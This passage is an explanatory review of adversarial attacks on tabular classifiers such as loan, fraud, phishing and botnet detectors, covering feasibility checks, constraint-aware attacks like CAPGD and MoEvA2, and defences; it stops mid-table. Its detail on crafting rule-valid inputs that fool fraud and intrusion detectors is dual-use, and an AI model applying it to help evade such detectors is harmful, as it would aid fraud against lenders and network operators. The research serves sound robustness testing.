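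Attacks that don't use gradients can also break the rules. Silva and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's final decisions, and it produced impossible category values when run without constraints.

The choice of model also affects how many adversarial examples are valid, and the structure of the rules does not explain this effect. In Grini and colleagues' experiments, PGD produced some valid examples against the simpler neural network and none against the convolutional one, with the same data and filter. They suggest that the more complex model's decision boundaries are harder to cross with changes that stay within the rules. But PGD did not take the rules into account when attacking either model, so a valid attack on the convolutional network may exist that this experiment could not find.

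## How a feasibility check works and what it stops

A feasibility check is a program that tests each input against the written domain rules before the model receives it. Most PGD examples break a rule, so the check can stop most of them. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that examples a system can detect this way "pose no risk". That is true of the examples the check catches, but the model's safety against other attacks depends on which inputs the attacker can still use.

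### From input to decision

The altered loan from the worked example has an amount of $10,500, a monthly rate of 0.95%, a term of 36 months and a stated instalment of $315.00. A check would handle it as follows:

1. The program receives the record in its original units, before any rescaling.
2. It tests types. Amounts have to be ordinary numbers, counts have to be whole, and each category has to be on a list of known options. The loan passes.
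3. It tests ranges. Loans of $10,500 and instalments of $315 are common, so the loan passes again.
4. It recomputes every feature that follows from others. The amount, rate and term give an instalment of $345.75.
5. It compares this with the stated instalment. The two differ by $30.75, and the tolerance is 50 cents.
6. It rejects the loan. If the difference had been within the tolerance, it would have passed the record to the model.

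*Active Tabular Augmentation via Policy-Guided Diffusion Inpainting* (2026) describes a working program that runs the same kinds of test, but to screen synthetic training records rather than to stop attacks. The program accepts a category only if it appears in the real training data, and requires every number to be finite. It also limits each numeric feature to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the real data, and enforces any known logical relations. The percentile limits would be too strict for a lender to reject records by, because about 2% of genuine values for each feature fall outside them. With ten unrelated features, about 18% of genuine records would fail.

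To test many different rules in the same way, a program can turn each one into a number that is zero when the rule holds. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) uses a checker of this kind, and the 2021 study by Simonetto and colleagues lists the conversions:

| Rule | Number the program computes |
|---|---|
| a must not exceed b | a − b if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
| a must equal b | The size of the difference between a and b |
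| a must be on a list | The distance from a to the nearest value on the list |
| Two rules must both hold | The sum of their numbers |
| At least one of two rules must hold | The smaller of their numbers |

For example, a network record must either use TCP or have no TCP flags. A UDP record with two flags misses the first condition by 1 and the second by 2. The record fails because the smaller number, 1, is above 0. Anyone correcting an honest mistake can also use these numbers to see which rule a record broke and by how much.

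The tolerance has to allow for how the data were stored. If a lender's files give monthly rates to two decimal places, a true rate of 1.005% might appear as 1.00%. On a $10,000 loan over 36 months, that rounding changes the recomputed instalment by 29 cents, so a check with a tolerance of one cent would reject many genuine loans.

Two programming errors can make a check fail even when its rules are right. The first is to overlook the "not a number" value that most programming languages have. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false, so a program that rejects a loan when the difference exceeds 50 cents will accept one whose instalment is "not a number", unless the type test has already caught it. The second error is to check a cleaned copy of the record and then give the model the original. If the program rounds 0.9 TCP to 1 before checking, the model must also receive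 the 1.

### Rejecting, repairing and clipping

A record that fails the check does not reach the model. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a system in which a monitoring program quarantines any input that breaks a rule and returns a rejection. A person can then look at the record or ask the sender to correct it.

Repair changes the record until it obeys the rules, and the model then classifies it. For the altered loan, the program would replace the stated instalment of $315.00 with $345.75. The attacker loses any advantage from the false instalment but keeps the changes to the amount and the rate, and the model may still misclassify the repaired record.

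In the 2021 study, Simonetto and colleagues gave PGD's examples to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The solver found a valid version within the budget for every example in the botnet data, but for only 2.43% of the records in the loan data. The model classified all the valid versions correctly in both datasets.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found the opposite for phishing pages. Only 3.3% of their PGD examples both fooled the model and obeyed the learned rules, but the figure rose to 67.1% after a solver repaired the others. The solver was part of the attack in this experiment, but a defender who used it to repair incoming records would also have let 67.1% through. Rejecting the invalid records would have limited the attack to 3.3%. Repair is convenient when most errors are accidental, but it can also turn an attacker's invalid examples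 into valid ones that still fool the model.

A defender also has less information than an attacker for repairing an example. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* rounds a fractional count towards its original value, so that rounding never pushes it past a limit. If an attack raises the number of open accounts from 12 to 12.6, the repaired value is 12. A defender who receives 12.6 doesn't know that the original was 12, and ordinary rounding gives 13. The paper repairs a relationship between features only if the rule defines one feature as a formula of others, because correcting features that depend on each other could continue indefinitely.

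Clipping moves an out-of-range value to the nearest permitted value. It leaves the altered loan unchanged because each of its values is individually within range. Zeng and colleagues tested a form of clipping as a defence and found no reliable benefit. Clipping can also damage genuine records. If a lender clips a genuine $45,000 loan to $40,000 and leaves the instalment alone, the record no longer satisfies the instalment formula and would fail a later check of it.

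### Where the check sits

A feasibility check is useful only if an inconsistent record can reach it. Some intrusion detectors capture network packets and compute their own features from them. The attacker controls the packets but not the calculation, so linked features such as the packet count and the bytes per packet always agree. PGD can produce a list of feature values that disagree, but the attacker has no way to submit it. A check on those relationships would reject a record only if the detector's own software had a fault.

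The same applies to a lender that asks for the amount and term, sets the rate itself and calculates the instalment. Replacing a submitted instalment with a recalculated one has the same effect as never asking for it. When a feature can be calculated exactly from others, calculating it internally is simpler than checking a submitted value and doesn't reject any honest applicants.

A feasibility check matters when an outsider supplies the values directly. A broker might send a lender complete loan records, including the instalment, through a programming interface. A web form might ask for both a date of birth and an age. In a power grid, many meters report separate readings, and the current flowing into a junction should equal the current flowing out. An attacker who controls one meter can break that balance, and the grid operator can't restore it by recomputing a single reading without deciding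 which meters to trust.

Many systems combine the two arrangements. In Simonetto and colleagues' credit-scoring example, the applicant can alter some features, and the lender's internal processing adds others, which the applicant may not know about, before the model makes its prediction. The lender does not need to check its own arithmetic, but it can still compare what the applicant wrote with data from elsewhere. If an applicant reports two open accounts and the credit bureau lists twelve, the applicant has made a false statement.

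The meaning of a violation rate from an experiment depends on where the system gets its features. If 82% of an attack's examples are invalid and the system computes its own features, the attacker could never have delivered that 82%, even without a check. The same invalid examples would be a real threat to a system that accepts feature values from outside and doesn't check them.

### What remains open to the attacker

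Without a feasibility check, an attacker can use any input in B, the ball around the original record x that the perturbation budget allows. With a check, the attacker can use only inputs in B ∩ V, where V is the set of all inputs that pass the check. Sheatsley and colleagues define the attacker's search this way, and Simonetto and colleagues (2024) use an equivalent definition.

Every point of B ∩ V is also in B, so the worst result the attacker can achieve cannot get worse:

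max of the loss over B ∩ V ≤ max of the loss over B

If no input in B causes an error, then no input in B ∩ V does either. A feasibility check therefore can't increase the worst-case error on valid inputs. It reduces that error only for records where every input in B that causes an error lies outside V.

A small example shows how much this depends on the model. The $10,000 loan keeps its rate and term, but the attacker can change the amount by up to $500 and the stated instalment by up to $17.14. Let u and v be the changes in the amount and the instalment, each as a fraction of its limit, so both run from −1 to 1. Valid loans lie on the line v = 0.969u. Two models each switch their prediction from default to repayment when a score exceeds 1.

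| Model's score | Highest score in the whole ball | Highest score among valid loans |
|---|---|---|
| u − v | 2 | 0.03 |
| u + v | 2 | 1.97 |

Both models are vulnerable without a check. The first responds to a mismatch between the amount and the instalment, which no valid loan has, so an exact check protects it completely. The second responds to larger loans with larger instalments. An attacker can raise both together and keep the loan valid, so the check doesn't protect the second model.

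How well the check protects the first model also depends on the tolerance. A tolerance of 50 cents leaves the attacker far short of a score of 1. Once the tolerance exceeds $16.61, the attacker can raise the amount by $500, leave the instalment almost unchanged, and fool the model with a loan that passes the check.

Running PGD and counting the invalid examples can't distinguish these two models. PGD might return an invalid example for either, for instance by moving the instalment slightly too far. The check would catch both, but an attacker who searched only among valid loans would still defeat the second model. Simonetto and colleagues (2021) therefore build the check into their definition of the attacker, who can submit only examples that satisfy all the rules.

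### The cost in rejected records

Genuine records sometimes break the written rules because of typing errors, rounding or cases that the rules' author didn't foresee. Even if few genuine records fail the check, they can cause far more rejections than attacks do.

Suppose a lender receives a million legitimate records and 100 adversarial ones. If 0.1% of the legitimate records break a rule, the check rejects 1,000 of them. If it also rejects 82 of the adversarial records, only about 7.6% of the 1,082 rejected records are adversarial. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 90 hours.

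Catching all 100 attacks would raise this proportion only to 9.1%. With 82 caught, attacks would make up at least half of the rejections only if no more than 82 of the million legitimate records failed, or about one in 12,000. The proportion also depends on how common attacks are. With 10,000 attacks and the same rates, the check would catch 8,200, and attacks would make up 89% of the rejections.

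Failure rates measured on genuine data are often higher than 0.1%. Ben-Tov and colleagues used four rules that two of the researchers had earlier derived by hand from the bank client data. Every genuine record satisfied three of the rules, but 0.2% of the records broke the fourth, which is that a student is single and no older than 35. Rules learned from data had much higher failure rates. The table applies several of these rates to the same million records, still assuming that the check catches 82 attacks.

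| Rules | Genuine records that fail | Genuine records rejected | Share of rejections that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.6% |
| The student rule | 0.2% | 2,000 | 3.9% |
| Network rules learned by Sheatsley and colleagues | 1.7% | 17,000 | 0.5% |
| Bank rules learned by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 11.7% | 117,000 | 0.07% |

Learned rules also involve a trade-off between catching errors and accepting genuine records. On the bank data, the 5,000 denial constraints caught about three quarters of the errors that Ben-Tov and colleagues planted. A set of 100 constraints rejected 0.9% of the genuine records but caught only 7.1% of the errors. The largest set, 7,000 constraints that each compared a record with 500 others, caught every planted error but rejected 85.6% of the genuine records.

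The acceptable rate of false rejections depends on what happens after a rejection. If a website asks an applicant to correct a mistyped instalment, the rejection does little harm. An intrusion detector that discards traffic gives no chance to correct the input, so a false rejection may interrupt a legitimate connection.

### Adding rules as a defence

A defender can also add rules that are hard to satisfy. In the 2021 study, Simonetto and colleagues gave their models extra features, each computed from two existing ones with an exclusive or (XOR). The new feature is 1 if exactly one of the two existing features is at or above its average in the training data, and 0 otherwise. The added rule requires the new feature to equal the value computed this way.

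For example, suppose the average loan is $15,000 and the average income is $75,000. A borrower who earns $90,000 and requests $14,000 is above average on income only, so the new feature is 1. An attacker who raises the loan to $15,500 must also change the new feature to 0. XOR jumps between 0 and 1 instead of changing smoothly, so it has no useful gradient that an attack could follow to decide when to switch the feature.

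Simonetto and colleagues limited the number of rules by pairing only the most influential features that an attacker can change, and by keeping the number of pairs below a quarter of the number of features. For the 47 loan features, this allows the ten pairs that five features can form. The models performed about as well on unaltered data as before.

The researchers assumed the attacker knew the added features and their rules, so the defence did not rely on secrecy. They compared it with adversarial retraining, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. The main test used their evolutionary search, which repeatedly mixes and mutates altered copies of a record and keeps the most promising ones. The table shows the percentage of records for which the search found a valid example that fooled the model.

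| Model and data | No defence | Retraining | Added rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, loans | 97.5 | 82.0 | 80.4 | About 77 |
| Neural network, botnet | 100 | 0.8 | 0 | Not tested |
| Random forest, loans | 41.5 | 3.9 | 19.7 | 0.8 |
| Random forest, botnet | 5.4 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Random forest, malware | 39.3 | 37.7 | 28.5 | 29.0 |
| Random forest, phishing | 31.9 | 22.1 | 21.0 | 15.9 |

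Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the added rules are as effective a defence as adversarial retraining. The rules did better in four of the six cases, but retraining was far better for the random forest on loans, and the rules slightly increased the attack's success on the botnet forest. The comparison also disadvantaged retraining somewhat, because its training examples stayed within a quarter of the distance the attack could use.

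The added rules were most effective against a gradient attack that includes the rules in its loss. They cut its success rate on the loan network from 9.85% to zero, while retraining cut it to 2.70%. The evolutionary search, which doesn't need gradients, still succeeded on four loans in five. The rules mainly slowed it down. Against the defended loan networks, it took about 100 rounds to reach a success rate that took 12 rounds without a defence.

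Part of the benefit may come from how the study measures distance. Changing a new feature from 0 to 1 is a change of 1, but the attack on the loan data had a total L2 budget of 0.2. If the distance includes the new features, as the paper's definition implies, the attack could not change any of them, so it could hardly ever move one of the five influential features across its average, even slightly.

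The budget for the botnet data was 4, which allows up to 16 such changes. The limit on pairs allows 171, drawn from 19 features, so each feature would belong to 18 pairs. Moving one feature across its average would change 18 new features at once, a distance of about 4.24, which is over the budget. This may help explain why the search failed completely against the botnet network.

A deployed system would normally compute the new features itself, since no applicant would submit them. The new features would then always match their definitions, so the added rules would never reject a record. If the budget applied only to the original features, an attacker could change them as freely as before. Any remaining protection would have to come from what the model had learned from the new features.

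Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest a variation to stop attackers who learn the rules from data. The defender would add a feature computed by a formula too complicated for the attacker's learning method to express. The researchers did not test this, and it would protect much less against an attacker who found out the formula.

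## Attacks that keep to the rules

A constraint-aware attack searches for adversarial examples that a feasibility check would accept. The attacker needs the written rules as well as access to the model. Many published attacks enforce only some of the rules. Of the 53 studies in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, 38 enforced types and ranges, 33 kept immutable features fixed, 28 dealt with relationships between features, and only 13 did all three.

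Researchers enforce relationships in three main ways. They subtract a penalty from the loss, repair the record after each step, or run an evolutionary search with feasibility as one of its goals.

### Penalties in the loss

The penalty is the number that a feasibility check computes for each rule, such as the size of the difference between the two sides of an equation. The attack then tries to maximise

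model's loss − sum of all penalties

On a feasible record every penalty is zero, so the attack is pursuing the model's loss alone.

The altered loan's stated instalment is $30.75 too low, so the penalty is 30.75. Suppose each extra dollar of instalment lowers the model's loss by 0.01 and each extra dollar of loan amount raises it by 0.002. Plain PGD would keep lowering the instalment and raising the amount. With the penalty included, the next step raises the instalment and lowers the amount, because the penalty changes by more than the loss. The penalty falls by 1 for each extra dollar of instalment and rises by about 0.033 for each extra dollar of amount.

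This example shows two weaknesses of the method. Once the instalment passes the correct value, the penalty's slope reverses and the next step lowers the instalment again. With steps of a fixed size, the instalment jumps back and forth across the correct value and may never settle on it. The result also depends on units. If the program measured the mismatch in thousands of dollars, an extra dollar of instalment would reduce the penalty by only 0.001 but reduce the loss by 0.01, so the attack would go on breaking the rule.

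### Repair after each step

An attack can also repair the record during the search by recalculating any feature that a rule defines as a formula of others, then computing the next gradient at the repaired record. If the repair undoes the attack's progress, later steps can make up for it by changing the same feature further or changing a different one.

An attack that repairs only its final result has no such opportunity. Chernikova and Oprea tested this on a classifier of malicious web domains. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack without constraints, then recalculated the dependent features in each finished example. Only 2 of 412 examples still fooled the model. Their own attack, FENCE, kept the features consistent throughout and succeeded on 98.3% of the same records at its largest budget. But in an experiment by Ben-Tov and colleagues, late repair worked for two thirds of the phishing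 pages.

The order of repair and projection matters too. C-PGD, a constrained version of PGD that Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2021, repairs the record and then applies the projection Π. The projection can break the rule again, as it did when it capped a correct instalment at $340. If the attack repairs last, the rule holds but the repaired record may lie outside the budget, so the attacker must then check the distance.

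C-PGD enforces some rules with penalties and the rest by repair. It follows the gradient of a penalty only if the penalty is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, so that moving downhill leads to the lowest point. The instalment formula multiplies the amount by an expression containing the rate, so its penalty is not convex when both can change, and C-PGD would have to enforce the formula by repair.

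### Evolutionary search

MoEvA2, the evolutionary search from the 2021 study, uses the model's predicted probabilities and the rules to score each candidate on three quantities, all of which it tries to minimise:

- the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, such as default
- the distance from the original record
- the sum of the penalties

The search starts with many copies of the original record. In each generation, it swaps blocks of feature values between pairs of candidates, then changes some values at random. These random changes never alter immutable features or move a value outside its permitted range, but they can break relationships between features.

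The search then decides which candidates to keep. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three quantities and better on at least one. Consider three altered loans:

| Candidate | Predicted probability of default | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.12 | 3 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.06 | 1 |

A dominates C, so the search will probably drop C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A satisfies the rules and B is closer to fooling the model. The search can keep both and combine them in the next generation. It can therefore pass through infeasible records on the way to a feasible one, which an attack that enforced every rule at every step could not do.

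Random changes are no more likely than gradient steps to satisfy an exact equation. But the search starts from a record that already satisfies it, so it can keep the amount, rate, term and instalment fixed and look for an attack by changing only the other features.

The search takes a lot of computation. In a later study, the same research group ran it for 100 generations with 100 new candidates in each, so it scored about 10,000 altered versions of each record. A real attacker would need either to query the system that many times or to have a good substitute model.

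### How the methods compared

The 2021 study ran these attacks against two neural networks, using 4,000 loan records and 389 botnet records that an attacker would want the model to misclassify. For each attack, the table gives the percentage of records for which it found a feasible example within the budget, the percentage for which it found an example that fooled the model, and the percentage for which it found a single example that met both conditions.

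| Attack | Loans: feasible | Loans: fooled model | Loans: both | Botnet: feasible | Botnet: fooled model | Botnet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then a solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

MoEvA2 defeated both networks with examples that a feasibility check would have accepted. A tester who ran only the first two attacks would have concluded that the check protected both networks completely.

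C-PGD did better than PGD on the loans, but its two goals seem to have conflicted. If obeying the rules and fooling the model had been independent, about 13.6% of the loans would have had an example that did both, but C-PGD achieved only 9.85%. On the botnet data, the penalties made the attack worse. C-PGD fooled the network far less often than PGD and still found no feasible examples. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the 360 relationships in the data. Each adds a term to the loss, and the gradients of these terms can point in different or even opposite directions.

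The loan results also show that PGD searched poorly, even leaving the rules aside. PGD ignored the relationships between features, so it could have found any example that MoEvA2 could. Yet it fooled the model on only 22.20% of the loans, and on at least 75% it missed a working example that existed within the budget.

MoEvA2 was less successful against random forests, but still did better than the older attack used for comparison in the study. The older attack found feasible adversarial examples only on the phishing data, for 8.50% of records, compared with 31.89% for MoEvA2.

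### A stronger gradient attack

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues asked whether C-PGD had failed because gradients are unsuited to constrained data or because the attack was badly designed. Their new version, Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), keeps the penalties and changes four things:

- **Adaptive steps.** The first step is twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased its objective, or if the best value has stopped improving. In a run of ten iterations, the first checkpoint comes at the third.
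- **Momentum.** Each move is 75% of the newly proposed step plus 25% of the previous move, which reduces zigzagging.
- **Repair.** After every projection, the attack recalculates each feature that a rule defines as a formula of others.
- **Two starting points.** The attack runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.

They tested CAPGD on five kinds of neural network and four datasets, with an L2 budget of 0.5. The table gives robust accuracy for some of the models, measured only on the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as loans that ended in default. An infeasible example counts as a failed attack.

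| Data | Model | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% |
| Loans | VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% |
| Loans | TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| Loans | TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% |
| Loans | STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% |
| Phishing | RLN | 94.4% | 92.8% | 12.6% |
| Hospital patients | RLN | 77.5% | 77.3% | 61.8% |
| Botnet | RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

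The same RLN loan model, under the same rules, seemed completely robust to C-PGD but had almost no robustness to CAPGD. Across all the models, CAPGD found valid adversarial examples for every record on which either of the other two gradient attacks had succeeded, and for 6,597 records on which both had failed.

Part of the gap may come from C-PGD's step sizes. C-PGD ran for ten iterations in this comparison. With that many, its published schedule starts with a step of a tenth of the budget and makes each later step a tenth the size of the one before. If the steps are as long as the schedule specifies, all ten together cover only about 11% of the budget.

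To see what each change contributed, the researchers removed the adaptive steps, the repair and the two starting points one at a time. Robust accuracy for the RLN loan model never rose above 5.3%, so no single change accounts for the fall from 68.3%. Removing repair hardly changed the phishing and hospital results, but it raised the TabNet loan model's robust accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4%. This is consistent with the kinds of rule involved, since the loan data include an exact formula for the instalment, while the phishing rules are inequalities and "if-then" statements, which give the repair step nothing to recalculate. The adaptive steps mattered most for the TabNet hospital model, where removing them raised robust accuracy from 10.2% to 42.3%.

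### Combining gradients with evolution

CAPGD did not change the accuracy of any of the five botnet models. The same paper therefore introduces the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which runs CAPGD on every record and then runs MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed. An example counts as a success only if it obeys the rules, fools the model and stays within the budget.

The two attacks complement each other. In a comparison across all the datasets and models, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records that no other attack could defeat, and MoEvA2 on 953. Running CAPGD first also saves time. Against the RLN loan model, CAA took 10 seconds and reduced robust accuracy to zero, while MoEvA2 alone took 50 seconds and left 0.8%. On the botnet data CAPGD contributed nothing, so CAA took slightly longer than MoEvA2 and achieved the same result:

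| Botnet model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The RLN result depended on how long the search ran. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the evolutionary search from 100 generations to 200, robust accuracy fell below 40% for both RLN and VIME, and with 1,000 generations it reached zero. TabTransformer and STG withstood even the longest search. Running CAPGD for more iterations had no effect on the botnet models.

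TabTransformer and STG may be robust under these rules, or the search may have failed. Raising the L2 budget from 0.5 to 5 lowered TabTransformer's robust accuracy to 86.5% and left STG's at 95.3%. STG drops many of its input features during training, so its robustness may come from relying mainly on features the attacker cannot change. But robust accuracy under any attack is only an upper limit on the true figure, and the loan results show that CAA can miss adversarial examples. Raising the budget from 1 to 5 increased the STG loan model's robust accuracy from 38.5% to 48.9%. The larger budget allows every example that the smaller one does, so the true worst case can't have improved, and the search must have done worse in the larger space.

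### Moving linked features together

FENCE shows that gradients can guide a valid attack on botnet data. It changes features one at a time instead of adding hundreds of penalties to the loss. Chernikova and Oprea sort the dependent features into families, such as all the traffic statistics for one network port. At each iteration, FENCE picks the feature with the largest gradient. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack changes one representative feature, such as the number of packets sent, and then recalculates the bytes, durations, minima and maxima to match. If the result is too far from the original, FENCE halves the change and tries again.

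On a botnet dataset with 756 features, the same number as in the CAPGD study, FENCE succeeded on 99% of records at an L2 distance of 16. This result is not directly comparable with CAPGD's because the models and budgets differ. FENCE requires a researcher to write an update procedure for each family, whereas C-PGD and CAPGD translate a list of rules automatically.

The botnet examples correspond to actions an attacker could really take. In one case, the attacker leaves the existing malicious traffic unchanged and opens 12 extra connections on port 443, each with 87 packets of 1,292 bytes, to a machine the attacker controls. An example from the web-domain experiment is less convincing, because the attack raised a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge this burden on the attacker and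 suggest making the feature immutable if it is too great.

### Newer methods

Fixed penalties give every rule the same weight regardless of its units or difficulty. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, replace them with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard method in constrained optimisation. For each rule j, the attack adds to the quantity it is minimising

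λ_j · v_j + ½ ρ_j · v_j²

where v_j is, roughly, the amount by which the record breaks the rule, ρ_j is a chosen penalty strength, and λ_j is a weight that the attack adjusts as it runs. While the rule remains broken, λ_j grows. For the altered loan, a mismatch of $30.75 would become steadily more expensive until correcting it was worth more than the progress towards fooling the model. The squared term pushes the record towards the rules even when the initial weights are poor.

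The main version of this attack looks for a universal perturbation, a single change that works on many different records. Its success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternative, depending on the dataset, and it ran at least 45 times faster than the fastest existing method. A universal change is hard to find when features must satisfy exact equations. Adding $500 to the amount and $16.61 to the instalment keeps a 36-month loan at 1% a month consistent with the instalment formula, but breaks the formula for a loan with a different rate. A universal attack on varied loans would therefore have to leave the linked features almost unchanged. The researchers also made a version that finds a separate change for each record.

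Another approach uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy records into realistic ones. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* alternates a few PGD steps with a refinement stage, in which the diffusion model moves the record towards the real data while the gradient of the penalty moves it towards satisfying the rules. This handles non-linear equations without a special solver, but the refinement can settle on a poor solution if the record starts too far from the real data.

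Attackers who see only a model's decisions can also enforce rules. Silva and colleagues added constraints to HopSkipJump and the similar Boundary Attack, then tested both attacks on network traffic. With the constraints, HopSkipJump kept categories valid, and enforcing the constraints took little extra time.

Researchers have also begun to attack tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and then make predictions on a new table from labelled examples. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) attacks them with CAPGD and CAA. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trains a small neural network to imitate the target's predicted probabilities, then runs a version of PGD with momentum on that network. This attack keeps features within their ranges but leaves out CAPGD's full repair step, so the paper does not call it CAPGD. The earlier results on loans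 suggest that this omission could make a model look safer than it is on data whose features must satisfy exact formulas.

### Whether rules protect a model

One research group has reached opposite conclusions on whether constraints add robustness. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues wrote that "constraints do not appear to make a domain robust". A year later, Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints do add robustness, mainly because enforcing them restored up to 34% of a model's accuracy.

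The 2020 study adapted JSMA, the attack that changes one influential feature at a time, so that it could raise or lower a feature and still follow network protocols. Its rules list which services, flags and other features can occur with each protocol. If the attack changes the service of a UDP record from TFTP to FTP, which runs over TCP, the program switches the protocol to TCP and sets to zero every feature that TCP does not allow.

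The researchers attacked 3,884 malicious records from NSL-KDD, trying to make the model label them as normal traffic. The attack reached 100% success on most attempted inputs, after changing about four features on average. In many examples, it set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised a count of accessed files, because records with those values in the dataset are overwhelmingly normal. These changes satisfy the protocol rules, but a network attack may no longer work when sent as chat traffic.

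Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily check whether an altered record was still a working attack. Instead, they froze random sets of features, reasoning that an attacker might need to preserve some. They used 317 malicious records, most of which the model had classified with high confidence. The attack success rate began to fall once the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features, and was just under 50% with five.

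The 2021 study differed in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Features in NSL-KDD | 41 | 11 |
| Rules | What each protocol permits | 5,330 rules learned from data |
| Limits for each type of traffic | None | Values must stay within those seen for the record's own class |
| When the rules apply | During the attack | Mainly afterwards, through a solver that can change up to 20% of the features |
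| Attacker's goal | A label of "normal" | Any wrong label |

The limits for each class of attack forbid services that never appear in that class, so they could have blocked many of the 2020 examples. They make it more plausible that an altered record is still malicious, but they also exclude new attacks that would work. The 2021 figure also depends on how well the solver could repair PGD's finished examples, so it is weak evidence about attackers who plan around the rules from the start.

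The 2021 study offers some evidence about such an attacker. When the researchers enforced the rules at every step, "archipelagos" of small, separate feasible regions appeared. These would hinder a gradient attack more than an evolutionary search, which can cross the infeasible space between them. The botnet results fit this pattern, since CAPGD failed on all five models and longer evolutionary searches defeated three.

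Attacks on all five botnet models had to satisfy the same 360 relationships between features and leave the same immutable features unchanged. With the longest search, robust accuracy was zero for three of the models and about 95% for the other two. The rules alone can't explain that difference, so any protection from the rules depended on what each model had learned.

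## How the treatment of invalid examples changes a robustness score

Researchers who attack the same model with the same budget can report very different scores, depending on how they treat invalid examples. They follow one of three procedures:

- Ignore the rules: run an ordinary attack and count every example that fools the model.
- Filter afterwards: run the same attack, then discard the examples that fail a feasibility check.
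- Enforce the rules: run a constraint-aware attack and count only the valid examples that fool the model.

Suppose a model classifies 100 records correctly. PGD then fools it on all 100, but a feasibility check rejects 82 of the altered records. A constraint-aware attack with the same budget finds valid adversarial examples for 90 of the original records.

| Procedure | Successful attacks | Robust accuracy |
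|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rules | 100 of 100 | 0% |
| Filter, counting rejected examples as failed attacks | 18 of 100 | 82% |
| Filter, leaving rejected examples out of the total | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| Enforce the rules | 90 of 100 | 10% |

The 82% reflects how rarely PGD happened to produce a valid record. At least 72 of the 82 rejected examples came from original records that also have a valid adversarial example, which PGD missed. The two filtered scores use the same attack and check and differ only in the denominator.

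When testers enforce the rules during the attack, or filter out invalid examples afterwards and count them as failed attacks, every success they count is a valid record that fools the model. The robust accuracy they measure is therefore an upper limit on the true figure under the rules, although filtering tends to give a much looser limit. If they ignore the rules, the score is neither an upper nor a lower limit, because invalid successes lower it and valid adversarial examples the attack missed raise it.

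Testers who have run both attacks can count a record as vulnerable if either attack found a valid example. In the case above, this gives between 90 and 100 vulnerable records, depending on how many of PGD's 18 valid successes are also among the other attack's 90.

### One network, four results

Zeng and colleagues designed their benchmark, FraudBench, to isolate the effect of the procedure. Each comparison uses the same data split, trained network, budget and random seed. The benchmark covers four public datasets:

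- 1.34 million Lending Club loans, of which 20% ended in default
- 590,540 online payments from a fraud-detection competition called IEEE-CIS, 3.5% of them fraudulent
- 1.30 million simulated card payments, 0.6% of them fraudulent
- 284,807 real card payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent, with anonymised features that have no written rules

The researchers used a tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that for testing. They trained a neural network, XGBoost (a model made of many decision trees) and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two models and logistic regression. The main attack on the neural network was CAPGD, the adaptive version of PGD, which they first ran without any rules. It took ten steps and could move each rescaled feature by up to 0.1.

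The attack enforced the loan rules by recalculating the instalment after every step. For the online and simulated payments, it reset each categorical feature to a single valid option. Another version also froze the features that an attacker couldn't change, such as credit-bureau records.

Fraud is rare, so a model that calls every payment legitimate has high accuracy. The benchmark therefore uses PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged records that are fraudulent) against recall (the share of frauds that the model flags). A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the fraud rate. The table gives the neural network's PR-AUC, averaged over three runs.

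| Data | No attack | Rules ignored | Filtered | Rules enforced | Enforced, with frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Simulated payments | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Card payments without rules | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.598 | Not tested | Not tested |

The next table counts the altered records that changed the network's prediction and obeyed all the rules.

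| Data | Filtered | Rules enforced | Enforced, with frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
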